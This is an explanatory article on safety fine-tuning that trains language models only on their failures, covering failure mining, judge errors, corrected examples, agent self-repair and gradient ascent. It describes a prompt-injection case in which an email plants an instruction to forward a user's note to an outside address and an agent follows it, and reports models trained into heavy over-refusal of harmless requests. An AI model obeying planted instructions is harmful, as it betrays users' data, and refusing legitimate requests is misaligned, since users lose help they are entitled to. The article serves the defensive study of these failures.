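# Training language models for safety only where they fail

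## What training only on failures means

Failure-only training is a family of methods that make a language model safer by updating it only on cases where it has already misbehaved. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 risky prompts, such as requests for weapon instructions framed as fiction, and the model answers 95 of them safely. Failure-only training would use only the other 5. Training on all 100 would be a small instance of broad safety training, which uses a wide mix of safety prompts, principles or documents whether or not the model fails on them.

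The split into 95 and 5 depends partly on chance. Models sample their answers with some randomness, so one complete run on a prompt (a rollout) can be safe and the next one harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 64 times on each of 5,000 adversarial prompts and had three classifier models vote on every answer. The model stayed safe in all 64 runs on 2,607 prompts and failed in all 64 on 5. It gave both safe and harmful answers on the other 2,388, and on about 900 of those it failed in no more than three runs. A developer who sampled once per prompt would label most of those 900 safe.

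### The training methods in outline

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a written answer, and each update raises the probability of that answer's tokens. Preference training uses a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update, and preference methods as working on the whole response and also supplying examples of what to avoid.

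Reinforcement learning does not need pre-written answers. The model generates its own responses, a scorer (a learned reward model, a judge or a program that checks the result) rates each one, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These responses are on-policy, meaning the current version of the model produced them. Answers from people, other models or an older version of the model are off-policy.

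Any of these methods can change a model a great deal. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model, and use KL divergence to measure how much the trained model differs from it. KL divergence is the average, over text drawn from one of the two models, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to that text. It is zero when the models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Developers also use it to limit how much the model changes, by adding a penalty that rises with the divergence.

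### Early history

The practice of focusing training on mistakes comes from computer vision. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector partly on its own false alarms. They ran it on images without faces, added whatever it wrongly flagged to the training set, and repeated the cycle. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) made this selection part of every training step. Its detector scores about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, and the update uses only the 128 with the highest loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

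Shrivastava and colleagues argued that the detector would not forget what it no longer trained on. If the selection neglects a class of object, the loss on that class rises until its examples are selected again. This works because the detector scores everything again at every step. Safety training often has no equivalent, because ordinary requests (a recipe, a bug fix) are not in the pool of risky prompts, so worse answers to them are never counted as failures.

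The idea of collecting corrections in the situations the learner itself reaches came from robotics. A program that imitates an expert driver trains on the positions the expert visits, so after its first error it may be somewhere the expert never was. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. This is on-policy correction, but it is not failure-only, because DAgger also keeps the situations the learner handled well.

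For language generation, the direct predecessor is *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019). He and Glass searched for inputs that made a dialogue model rate hostile sentences from a list ("no one will help you") as likely as normal replies, then trained the model to give those sentences lower probability. On a corpus of technical-support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the listed sentences before training and for none afterwards. On a second list kept out of training, the share fell from 12.6% to 2%. The method needed ordinary training mixed in to preserve the model's original performance. It also made common words such as "you" and "are" less likely in normal text, because they appeared in many of the hostile sentences, so He and Glass exempted the most frequent words from the penalty.

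### Three separate choices

That exemption changed which words in the bad replies the training made less likely. It didn't change the prompts or the decision to train against bad replies. A developer can make each of these three choices independently, though the phrase "only on failures" tends to obscure the differences between them.

Gupta and colleagues first select the prompts, keeping only those that the model sometimes answers safely and sometimes doesn't. If the model never fails on a prompt, there is nothing to correct, and if it always fails, there is no safe answer to copy. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, work with agents that use software tools, and their verifiers also mark a run as failed when the agent refuses a legitimate task. They collect new failures after each round of training because the updated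 model fails in different places.

Suppose one of the developer's five failures is a harmful reply to a disguised request. Training can lower that reply's probability without specifying a replacement. It can also discard the reply and fine-tune on a corrected one, or keep both as a preference pair. Or the developer can run reinforcement learning with a cost, a harmfulness score that is positive only when a response violates the rule. These methods differ greatly in how much information they give the model about what to do instead. Lowering the probability gives almost none, because the lost probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this effect for wrong answers in mathematics. Lowering the probability is therefore enough if the model's next most likely reply is a refusal,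 but not if it is another harmful reply.

The remaining choice is which tokens to train on. Most tokens in a harmful reply are harmless, and *TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that suppressing all of them penalises harmless text and may leave likely harmful alternatives in place. It trains on preference pairs but suppresses the rejected reply only at the positions where its probability is highest relative to the reference model. At those positions, it also lowers the probability of the model's most likely alternatives. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) instead limits training to 50 tokens from the vocabulary. It builds a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the internal activations of a copy of the model, which makes the copy refuse everything, and then trains the model to be closer to that teacher on those tokens.

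| Family | Prompts used | Bad response | Where the signal falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering probability (He and Glass) | Inputs found to trigger the bad reply | Lowered | All but the commonest words |
| Corrected examples (Gupta and colleagues) | Prompts that sometimes fail | Replaced by the model's own safe answer | The whole safe answer |
| Repaired agent runs (Yin and colleagues) | Tasks the current model fails | Replaced by a repair, then reinforcement learning | The whole repaired run |
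| Preference pairs (TRACE) | A fixed set of harmful requests | Paired with a safe answer | Weighted tokens in the safe answer, selected positions in the bad one |
| Penalty-only reinforcement learning | A general mix | Penalised, at zero cost otherwise | Usually the whole response |
| Localised distillation (SafeSteer) | 100 harmful requests drawn at random | Pulled towards a refusing copy | 50 vocabulary tokens |

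SafeSteer applies its training signal to very few tokens but does not select prompts by failure. The agent method of Yin and colleagues strictly filters the tasks used in training and then applies its signal to entire runs. Good results from limiting the tokens are therefore weak evidence for limiting the prompts or tasks, and vice versa.

### The case for training narrowly

On the 95 prompts that the model already answers safely, further updates use computation and change the weights for little gain. Training can also require little data. SafeSteer uses 100 harmful prompts and no general-purpose data, less than 1% of the data that competing methods used. This shows that a small amount of safety data can be enough, but because the prompts are a random sample, it doesn't show whether failures are the right data to pick.

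*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that how far a model drifts from its base model, measured as KL divergence on the newly trained task, predicts how much it forgets of its other skills. The same relationship held for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and supervised fine-tuning could even outperform reinforcement learning when its target answers were the ones closest to the base model. If so, a safety correction that stays close to what the model already does should cause little forgetting.

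Using few training examples is only weak evidence that a model will lose little on other tasks, because the relationship between KL divergence and those losses does not include the number of examples. Training on five failures until the model gets them right can change it more than training on a hundred examples it already mostly gets right. The relationship was also looser in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.

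Evidence about where in a reply the safety decision happens also supports failure-only training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call safety alignment a "localized correction problem". They compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its prompt, on 500 harmful examples. The two diverged sharply within the first 10 tokens of the reply, and the gap faded after about the 30th. Their method trains the model to match the instructed copy on both harmful and benign prompts, without selecting failures. The gradient is close to zero where the two already agree, so most of the correction falls on the tokens where the model was going wrong. This is a soft version of failure-only training that still includes benign prompts.

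*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* found that penalising only errors in mathematics training improved accuracy without reducing the variety of the model's answers. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) only partly confirmed this. On one Qwen mathematics model, negative-only training merely matched a standard algorithm when the model had 32 attempts at each problem, and the paper concludes that the benefit is limited to certain models. The analogy with safety is also imperfect, because a model can avoid nearly every safety penalty by refusing to answer, which would not solve a mathematics problem.

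### Shared weights

The main reason to expect trouble is that a model has one set of weights for everything it does. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use an approximation from Ren and Sutherland for what happens to the prediction on a prompt $x'$ after one training step on a different prompt $x$ with answer $y$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

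Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the training example exerts on the model's raw output scores. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the weights that control the output on $x$ also control the output on $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The loss on $x'$ does not appear in the equation, so setting it to zero stops $x'$ from pushing on the weights but does not prevent the change that comes through $\mathcal{K}$. It also removes the correction that a broad mix provides, where a harmless prompt that the model starts to refuse produces a loss, and training on that loss reduces the refusals.

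Lu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{K}$ for the first token of the reply. It was high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process", and it stayed high throughout training. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals, plus 20,000 ordinary examples. The two larger models came to refuse over 90% of toxic prompts, but also over 20% of the harmless lookalikes. The toxic prompts came from a general dataset, so this was not failure-only training. Still, refusals spread to harmless prompts even though ordinary examples outnumbered safety examples twenty to one.

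Gupta and colleagues did select by failure, and the spread was much worse. Training on the half of the mixed-record prompts that the 8B model failed most often cut its attack success rate on one benchmark from 11.5% to 2.1%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts written to look like attacks from 22.4% to 83.8%. The same amount of training on ordinary prompts raised those refusals only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the safety examples rather than from fine-tuning itself. The experiment didn't test broad safety data, so it doesn't show whether that would have spread less.

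Refusal is the most visible trait that training shifts, but others shift too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompting or training to push models towards one of 24 traits at a time, and scored all the others. An untargeted trait typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target (a median ratio of 0.27). Some of that is probably noise, because the figure averages absolute changes and they ran each combination only once. Some of it was drift, a characteristic change that appeared whichever trait they targeted. Some shifts were undesirable, as when fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests. The ratio may not apply to repairs of single failures, because the study targeted whole traits, but a test of mathematics or coding would have missed most of these changes.

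### What to measure

A developer who trains on the 5 failures needs to measure at least three things afterwards. The first is the targeted failure, usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain the harmful behaviour. This test should include new prompts of the same kind and the 95 that the model used to pass, since an update can make the model fail those too. The second is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. The third is general capability, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. A loss of capability caused by safety training is called the safety tax. Fu and colleagues report harmfulness, over-refusal and reasoning separately. This is the right practice because a model that refuses every risky-sounding request has an attack success rate of zero and may still reason well.

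Agents that over-refuse leave legitimate tasks unfinished. Yin and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B-Instruct without their method's over-refusal objective. On tasks where an attacker had planted malicious instructions, the attack success rate hardly changed (55.8%, compared with 54.0% for the full method), but the agent completed only 30.2% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 39.2% for the full method.

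## Collecting failures and training on corrected versions

In the simplest way to learn from failures, a developer runs the model on risky prompts, picks out the bad responses, replaces each with a good one and fine-tunes the model on the replacements. Finding the bad responses, which researchers call failure mining, is the laborious part. The chat-model study by Gupta and colleagues is the plainest example of this procedure, and it includes a control.

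### From prompts to a training set

Gupta and colleagues drew their 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests disguised in forms such as role-play and hypotheticals. They used 64 rollouts per prompt. If the model fails on a prompt with probability $h$, then $K$ rollouts include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-h)^K$. For a prompt on which the model fails 5% of the time, this probability is 5% with one rollout and about 96% with 64.

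Once the three classifiers have voted, the prompt's harmful rate is the share of its rollouts that at least two of them marked as harmful:

$$hr(p) = \frac{\text{harmful rollouts of } p}{K}$$

Dropping the prompts with a harmful rate of 0 or 1 leaves 2,388 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmfully in some runs but not others. Only 239 of these had a harmful rate of 60% or more. The paper's text gives the number of prompts that failed in three runs or fewer as about 900, but its table gives 741.

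The training then goes through the prompts from the highest harmful rate to the lowest, and the reported results come from the halfway point, after 1,194 prompts. The last prompts before that cutoff had 6 harmful rollouts out of 64, or 9.4%, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 19%. Sixty-four rollouts are enough to distinguish a prompt that usually fails from one that occasionally does, but not to order the prompts near the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the halfway point after looking at the distribution.

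Producing 1,194 training examples this way takes 320,000 responses and 960,000 classifier verdicts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this computation as the bottleneck for any method that repeats the search for failures after each update, and proposes sampling a small but varied set of responses per prompt instead of a large random one.

### When the judge is wrong

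The quality of the training set depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gathered 6,642 human labels on responses that four open models gave under attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges, including Llama-Guard-3, which Gupta and colleagues also used. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

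That figure is too pessimistic for ordinary use. People labelled only the responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. On less convoluted material, automated and human totals can be close. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o marked 150 of 300 responses as unsafe and human raters marked 136, although similar totals can hide errors that cancel out.

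Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the *Coin Flip* audit, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on responses that every other judge got wrong. A two-out-of-three vote removes errors that only one classifier makes, but not errors that most of them share.

Repeated sampling makes a false alarm on any given prompt more likely. Suppose the vote wrongly flags one safe response in 400. Over 64 rollouts, about 15% of the prompts on which the model never fails would then show at least one "failure". By the text's figures, about 465 of the 8B model's prompts had exactly one harmful rollout, and this small error rate could account for nearly all of them. The cutoff at six harmful rollouts protects well against such random errors, but not against a judge that flags a topic every time. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025)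 found safety filters flagging harmless historical and medical text because it contained terms such as "bomb" or "Nazi party". If a developer used such a filter to collect failures, the "correction" would teach the model to refuse questions it had answered properly.

Missed failures do more harm, since the model may then train on them. Gupta and colleagues pick the training target at random from the rollouts judged safe. If a prompt's true harmful rate is $h$ and the judges miss a fraction $m$ of harmful responses, then (ignoring false alarms) the chance that the target is itself harmful is

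$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)}$$

With $m$ at 10%, that chance is about 1% for a prompt that fails one time in ten, and 47% for a prompt that fails nine times in ten. Ranking the hardest prompts first therefore also puts the least trustworthy targets first. This probably did limited damage here, because only 115 prompts had a measured failure rate of 80% or more, but a developer who collected failures from a weaker model would find many more such prompts.

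### Choosing the corrected answer

Copying one of the model's own safe rollouts means that a modest change in probabilities is enough to make the safe answer the usual one, because the model already gives it some of the time. However, this method drops the prompts on which the model always fails, and these are arguably the ones that most need correcting. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not try, having a stronger model write a safe answer and the target model rephrase it in its own style.

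The wording of the answer matters as well. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a statement that declines and a rationale that explains why. Models trained on rationales alone refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on other response formats, whether the safety dataset had 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples. This is likely because a stock statement fits every risky-looking prompt, so the model can learn to produce it from the prompt's superficial features, whereas to write a rationale it has to identify what is wrong with the particular request.

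Gupta and colleagues kept the same target answer for each prompt throughout the experiment, so differences between their training arms come from which prompts the model saw.

### The five training arms

The Hard arm trains on the half of the 2,388 prompts with the highest harmful rates, and the Random arm trains on a random half of the same prompts. The Control arm trains on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, paired with the model's own answers. Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed alternate each harmful prompt with a long role-play or hypothetical prompt that resembles an attack but asks for nothing harmful. Gupta and colleagues ran all five arms on the 8B model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

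| Arm | Attack success, 8B | Lookalikes refused, 8B | Plain harmless prompts refused, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Lookalikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
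| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on failures alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the model then refused so many harmless requests that look a little like attacks that it became useless for them. The 8B model also came to refuse about a third of plain harmless prompts, up from one in 22. The training data made this likely. Each of the 1,194 examples pairs an attack-like prompt with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and nothing in the set rewards the model for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak fits the data well.

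The Control arm shows how much of this comes from fine-tuning itself. On the 8B model, fine-tuning alone accounted for only a small part of the rise in refusals and didn't lower attack success. On ClearHarm, a set of undisguised harmful requests, attack success rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, so fine-tuning on innocuous material had weakened the model's existing safety. On the 3B model, however, the Control arm cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%, so some of that model's improvement in the other arms may not come from learning about failures.

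Hard and Random both use prompts that the model had failed at least once, so neither represents broad safety training. Comparing them tests only whether it helps to concentrate on the worst failures. In the unmixed arms, the choice made little difference. With lookalikes mixed in, training on the hardest half lowered attack success by about 3 points on both models compared with Random, but raised the refusal rate on WildJailbreak lookalikes by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 points on the 3B model.

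Mixing recovered a lot of the lost helpfulness, although even Hard-Mixed refuses lookalikes more than twice as often as the untrained 8B model. The cost in safety is somewhat larger than the paper's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues write that all three safety benchmarks remain well below the base model. On the second benchmark, WildGuardMix, the untrained 8B model had an attack success rate of 3.2%, Hard-Mixed had 2.9% and Random-Mixed had 4.4%. Mixed training on that benchmark thus gained nearly nothing or lost ground. (A control run of the same length as the mixed arms did slightly worse still, at 5.0%.)

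The evaluation has two limitations. The mining sampled 64 varied answers per prompt, whereas the final tests took only the single most likely answer. A prompt that fails in 3 runs out of 64 would usually pass such a test, so the 2.1% is a poor measure of the rare failures that the mining looked for. The six test sets also measure only attack success or refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affected the models' mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

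### Counting refusals as failures

If failure means only harm, a second round of mining on the Hard model would find little to correct, because the model gives very few harmful responses. The developer would stop there, with a model that refuses more than four in five harmless lookalikes. Over-refusal is the main damage that this kind of training does, so it should count as a failure too. The pool should therefore include harmless prompts alongside the risky ones, especially harmless prompts that look like attacks.

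The mixed arms only partly extend failure mining to harmless prompts. To build the harmless half, Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each lookalike prompt and kept the prompt if the model answered at least once. About 91% passed, and the untrained 8B model refused only 17.5% of these rollouts, so it already handled most of the kept prompts well. They served more as a retain set, data that preserves existing behaviour, than as mined failures. The matching experiment would select lookalikes that the model sometimes refuses, just as the harmful half selects prompts that it sometimes gets wrong. Refusals would also be easier to judge than harmful answers because they are more regular, and Gupta and colleagues relied on a single classifier to detect them.

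The training objective in *Every Sample Counts* (2026) covers both kinds of error by requiring the probability of a refusal to be high on unsafe prompts and low on every safe prompt. The second requirement applies to each prompt separately, so refusing a single harmless question violates it even if the average refusal rate is acceptable.

### Collecting again after each update

Gupta and colleagues collected failures only once, but a fixed list becomes outdated as the model trains. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes collecting new attacks against every version of the model, so that the data also cover weaknesses that earlier updates introduced.

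Safin-1.5 takes the loop from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, who ran it on four open models. In each round, three automated attack methods probe the current model, and the successful attacks become the training material. An automated researcher (GPT-4o, in their set-up) then tries out combinations of attack data and training methods. A candidate $M'$ can replace the current model $M_t$ only if it passes all three of these tests:

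$$ASR(M') < ASR(M_t), \qquad BC(M') \ge BC(M_0) - \epsilon, \qquad IF(M') \ge IF(M_0) - \epsilon$$

$ASR$ is the attack success rate, $BC$ is the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers, $IF$ is a score for following instructions, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The last two tests compare the candidate with $M_0$, the model before the first round. If they compared it with the previous round's model instead, each update could reduce helpfulness slightly, and the losses would add up.

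The first candidate models train on current safety data alone. If a candidate refuses too many harmless requests, the system adds harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data. If a candidate gets worse at following instructions, the system mixes in general tasks or trains less. The recipes that pass may therefore use more than failures as training data.

On Qwen3.6-27B, two accepted rounds cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 11.05% to 0.45%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share the model answered rose from 96.0% to 98.8%. On Ministral-3-14B, attack success fell from 85.15% to 2.60%, and the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 96.0% to 93.2%. These trade-offs are much better than those Gupta and colleagues obtained, but XSTest questions are short and plainly worded, so the figures are not comparable with refusal rates on long, jailbreak-shaped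 prompts.

The acceptance test also doesn't prevent losses in abilities it doesn't measure. Ministral dropped from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the test leaves out. On all four models, the process ended after one to three accepted rounds because no further candidate passed. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two others that also train on adversarial prompts, so the results don't show whether a broad safety mix would have done better or worse.

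### Repairing an agent's own runs

Corrected versions are harder to obtain for an agent that uses tools. The failure may be one bad action in the middle of a long run, and copying a safe run from elsewhere could discard a lot of useful work. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from expert demonstrations. It plants malicious instructions in the tool outputs and keeps the expert's correct actions as the training target. Yin and colleagues instead start from the agent's own failed runs. In their method, FATE ("failure-trajectory evolution"), the agent itself proposes the repairs.

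One of their examples shows what a repair involves. A user asks the agent to find an email from a travel coordinator and add the flight's arrival time to a note. The email contains the time, and below it an instruction from an attacker to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to send the note and never updates it. Automatic checks, which Yin and colleagues call verifiers, score this run from 0 to 1 on four objectives:

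- **Security:** 0, because the agent followed the attacker's instruction.
- **Utility:** 0.25, because it did not finish the user's task.
- **Avoiding over-refusal:** 1, because it did not refuse a legitimate request.
- **Trajectory control:** 0.4, because it attempted an action that the user had not authorised.

Any run that violates at least one objective counts as a failure. The agent then receives the task, its failed run and the verifiers' feedback, and writes eight repaired versions. For tasks with a working environment, the system resets the environment to its starting state, carries out each repair and scores what happened. This is much better than asking a language model whether the repair looks safe. In the example, the chosen repair reads the arrival time, updates the note, ignores the planted instruction and sends nothing.

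To select repairs, the system first discards those that score below set minimums for utility, trajectory control and avoiding over-refusal. For a legitimate task under attack, the minimums are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, which removes repairs that are safe only because they refuse. The system then discards any repair if another is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. The remaining repairs form the Pareto front.

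Security has no minimum of its own. Suppose one repair scores 1.0 for security and 0.8 for utility, and another scores 0.4 for security and 1.0 for utility, with the rest about equal. Neither dominates the other, so the unsafe one stays on the front. A further score then chooses among the survivors:

$$r = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m z_m - \lambda \max_m w_m(1-z_m)$$

Here $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets the size of an extra penalty for the worst weighted shortfall. Security has the largest weight on tasks under attack (0.35), so the system would choose the safer repair in this case. But if all eight repairs of a run were insecure and at least one met the other minimums, the system could still accept an insecure one.

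The agent then trains on 2,048 selected repairs per round. Next, in a reinforcement learning stage, it samples eight new repairs for each failure and becomes more likely to produce those that score above the average of the eight. In both stages, the prompt still contains the failed run and the feedback. The agent has neither when it starts a new task, so the method relies on repair practice also reducing mistakes on the first attempt. By default, the whole process runs for two rounds.

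### What FATE achieved

On held-out tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for planted instructions, FATE reduced the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B-Instruct from 81.2% to 54.0%. The agent completed 39.2% of legitimate tasks while under attack, up from 13.2%. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from the user, compliance fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. Unlike the Hard arm of Gupta and colleagues, the trained agent refused slightly fewer legitimate tasks (8.2%, down from 10.4%), and its success on harmless tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%. Four other model families showed similar changes.

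The abstract reports reductions of 33.5% in attack success and 82.6% in harmful compliance "compared with strong baselines". Those percentages match the drop from the untrained model, from 0.812 to 0.540 for attack success and from 0.719 to 0.125 for harmful compliance. The best runtime defence against planted instructions, a filter that limits which tools the agent can use, reached an attack success rate of 0.552 without any training. FATE's rate is 1.2 percentage points lower, and more than half of the attacks still succeed under either defence. The case for FATE is stronger on usefulness, since the agent with the filter completed only 31.2% of the tasks.

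The variants that Yin and colleagues tested on the same 8B model help to locate the source of the gains.

| Training variant | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Longer training without mined failures | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Repairs picked at random | 64.2% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
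| No re-scoring by verifiers | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| No Pareto selection | 58.6% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| No reinforcement learning stage | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Safety as the only objective | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Even without quality control, training on randomly picked self-repairs lowers attack success by 17 points, compared with 27 for the full method. The verifiers and balanced selection account for the difference, and they matter more for finishing the user's tasks. Optimising for safety alone comes within about a point of the full method on attack success, but its task completion rate is over 10 points lower. Stricter minimums for the repairs lowered attack success a little further, to 51.8%, but also cut task completion to 33.4%.

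Training on the agent's own repairs also worked better than training on those of a stronger outside model, which supports the idea that models learn more easily from targets close to their existing behaviour. Weak models benefit less because they must write the repairs themselves. With Qwen3-0.6B, FATE lowered attack success only from 88.4% to 71.8%.

The exact sizes of these effects deserve some caution. The paper reports some rows under two names. The figures for safety as the only objective appear as "SFT + safety-only GRPO" in the main ablation (GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm) and as "top-security-only selection" in the appendix, although choosing repairs by their security score and running reinforcement learning are different operations. The figures for no re-scoring also match, to the third decimal, those for a run that kept a quarter of the verifier calls. Most of the AgentHarm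 rates are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of around 64 tasks, in which case the difference between 12.5% and 14.1% would be a single task.

Yin and colleagues did not train any variant on a broad mix of safety data. The run with longer training and no mined failures rules out extra computation as the explanation for the gains, but it doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved with general safety examples.

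### When a simulator defines failure

In self-driving, the judge can be close to objective. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path from a camera image. A simulator replays each planned path and marks it as a failure if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The simulator also records details such as when the collision happens and what the car hits, so the training data don't rely on a language model's opinion of what went wrong.

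Sun and colleagues corrected each failed path by searching a bank of human paths for one that was close to it and safe in the same scene, rather than using the path a human driver took in that scene. They argue that most of a failed plan is usually fine, and that replacing all of it teaches unnecessary changes. With the same failures and diagnoses, training on the nearby corrections gave an overall driving score of 88.6, against 88.2 for the human driver's own path and 87.7 before any correction. The small gain over the human driver's path probably came from the nearby paths being closer to what the model already did, since they scored slightly lower as driving (95.4 against 95.8 on average).

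Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, as did a model that had skipped the correction stage. The model trained on nearby corrections avoided at-fault collisions in 98.7% of cases, compared with 97.8% for the model that skipped correction. However, it scored lower for progress along the route, at 87.2 against 88.8, even though a simulator served as the judge and the corrections were chosen to change as little as possible.

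## Lowering the probability of harmful responses

Corrected responses take effort to produce, and if a model always fails on a prompt, none of its own responses can serve as a safe example. A developer can avoid both problems by training the model to make its harmful responses less likely. This method needs only the failures as training data, and it doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

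### One step of gradient ascent

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on harmful responses by computing the same gradient and updating the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a dangerous request: a harmful answer with probability 0.60, a harmful paraphrase with 0.30 and a refusal with 0.10. The model gets these probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. For the harmful answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is its probability minus 1. For each of the others it is simply that response's probability. One ascent step of size 1 therefore changes the three logits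 by −0.40, +0.30 and +0.10, and the new probabilities are

$$\frac{0.60\,e^{-0.40}}{0.918} \approx 0.44, \qquad \frac{0.30\,e^{0.30}}{0.918} \approx 0.44, \qquad \frac{0.10\,e^{0.10}}{0.918} \approx 0.12$$

where 0.918 is the sum of the three numerators.

The harmful answer's probability fell by 16 percentage points. Of these, 14 went to the paraphrase and 2 to the refusal, so the total probability of a harmful response fell only from 90% to 88%. A proportional split would have given the paraphrase 12 points. It got more because the step also raised its logit more than the refusal's, and repeating the step makes this imbalance worse.

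| Steps taken | Harmful answer | Harmful paraphrase | Refusal | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After four steps, the model almost never gives the targeted answer, but it is more harmful than it was at the start. A developer who tracked only the targeted answer would think the training had worked.

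The example is pessimistic in that it treats the paraphrase as unrelated to the answer. A real model produces both with the same weights, so suppressing one may suppress the other. The safety experiments give some evidence on how much this happens.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the "squeezing effect". They use it to explain why even the preferred responses become less likely when direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs, runs for too long.

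Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), sets out the result for a simplified model in which only the last layer trains. The penalised output always loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs always gains some. The remaining outputs tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the model was already confident in one output or when the penalised output was already unlikely.

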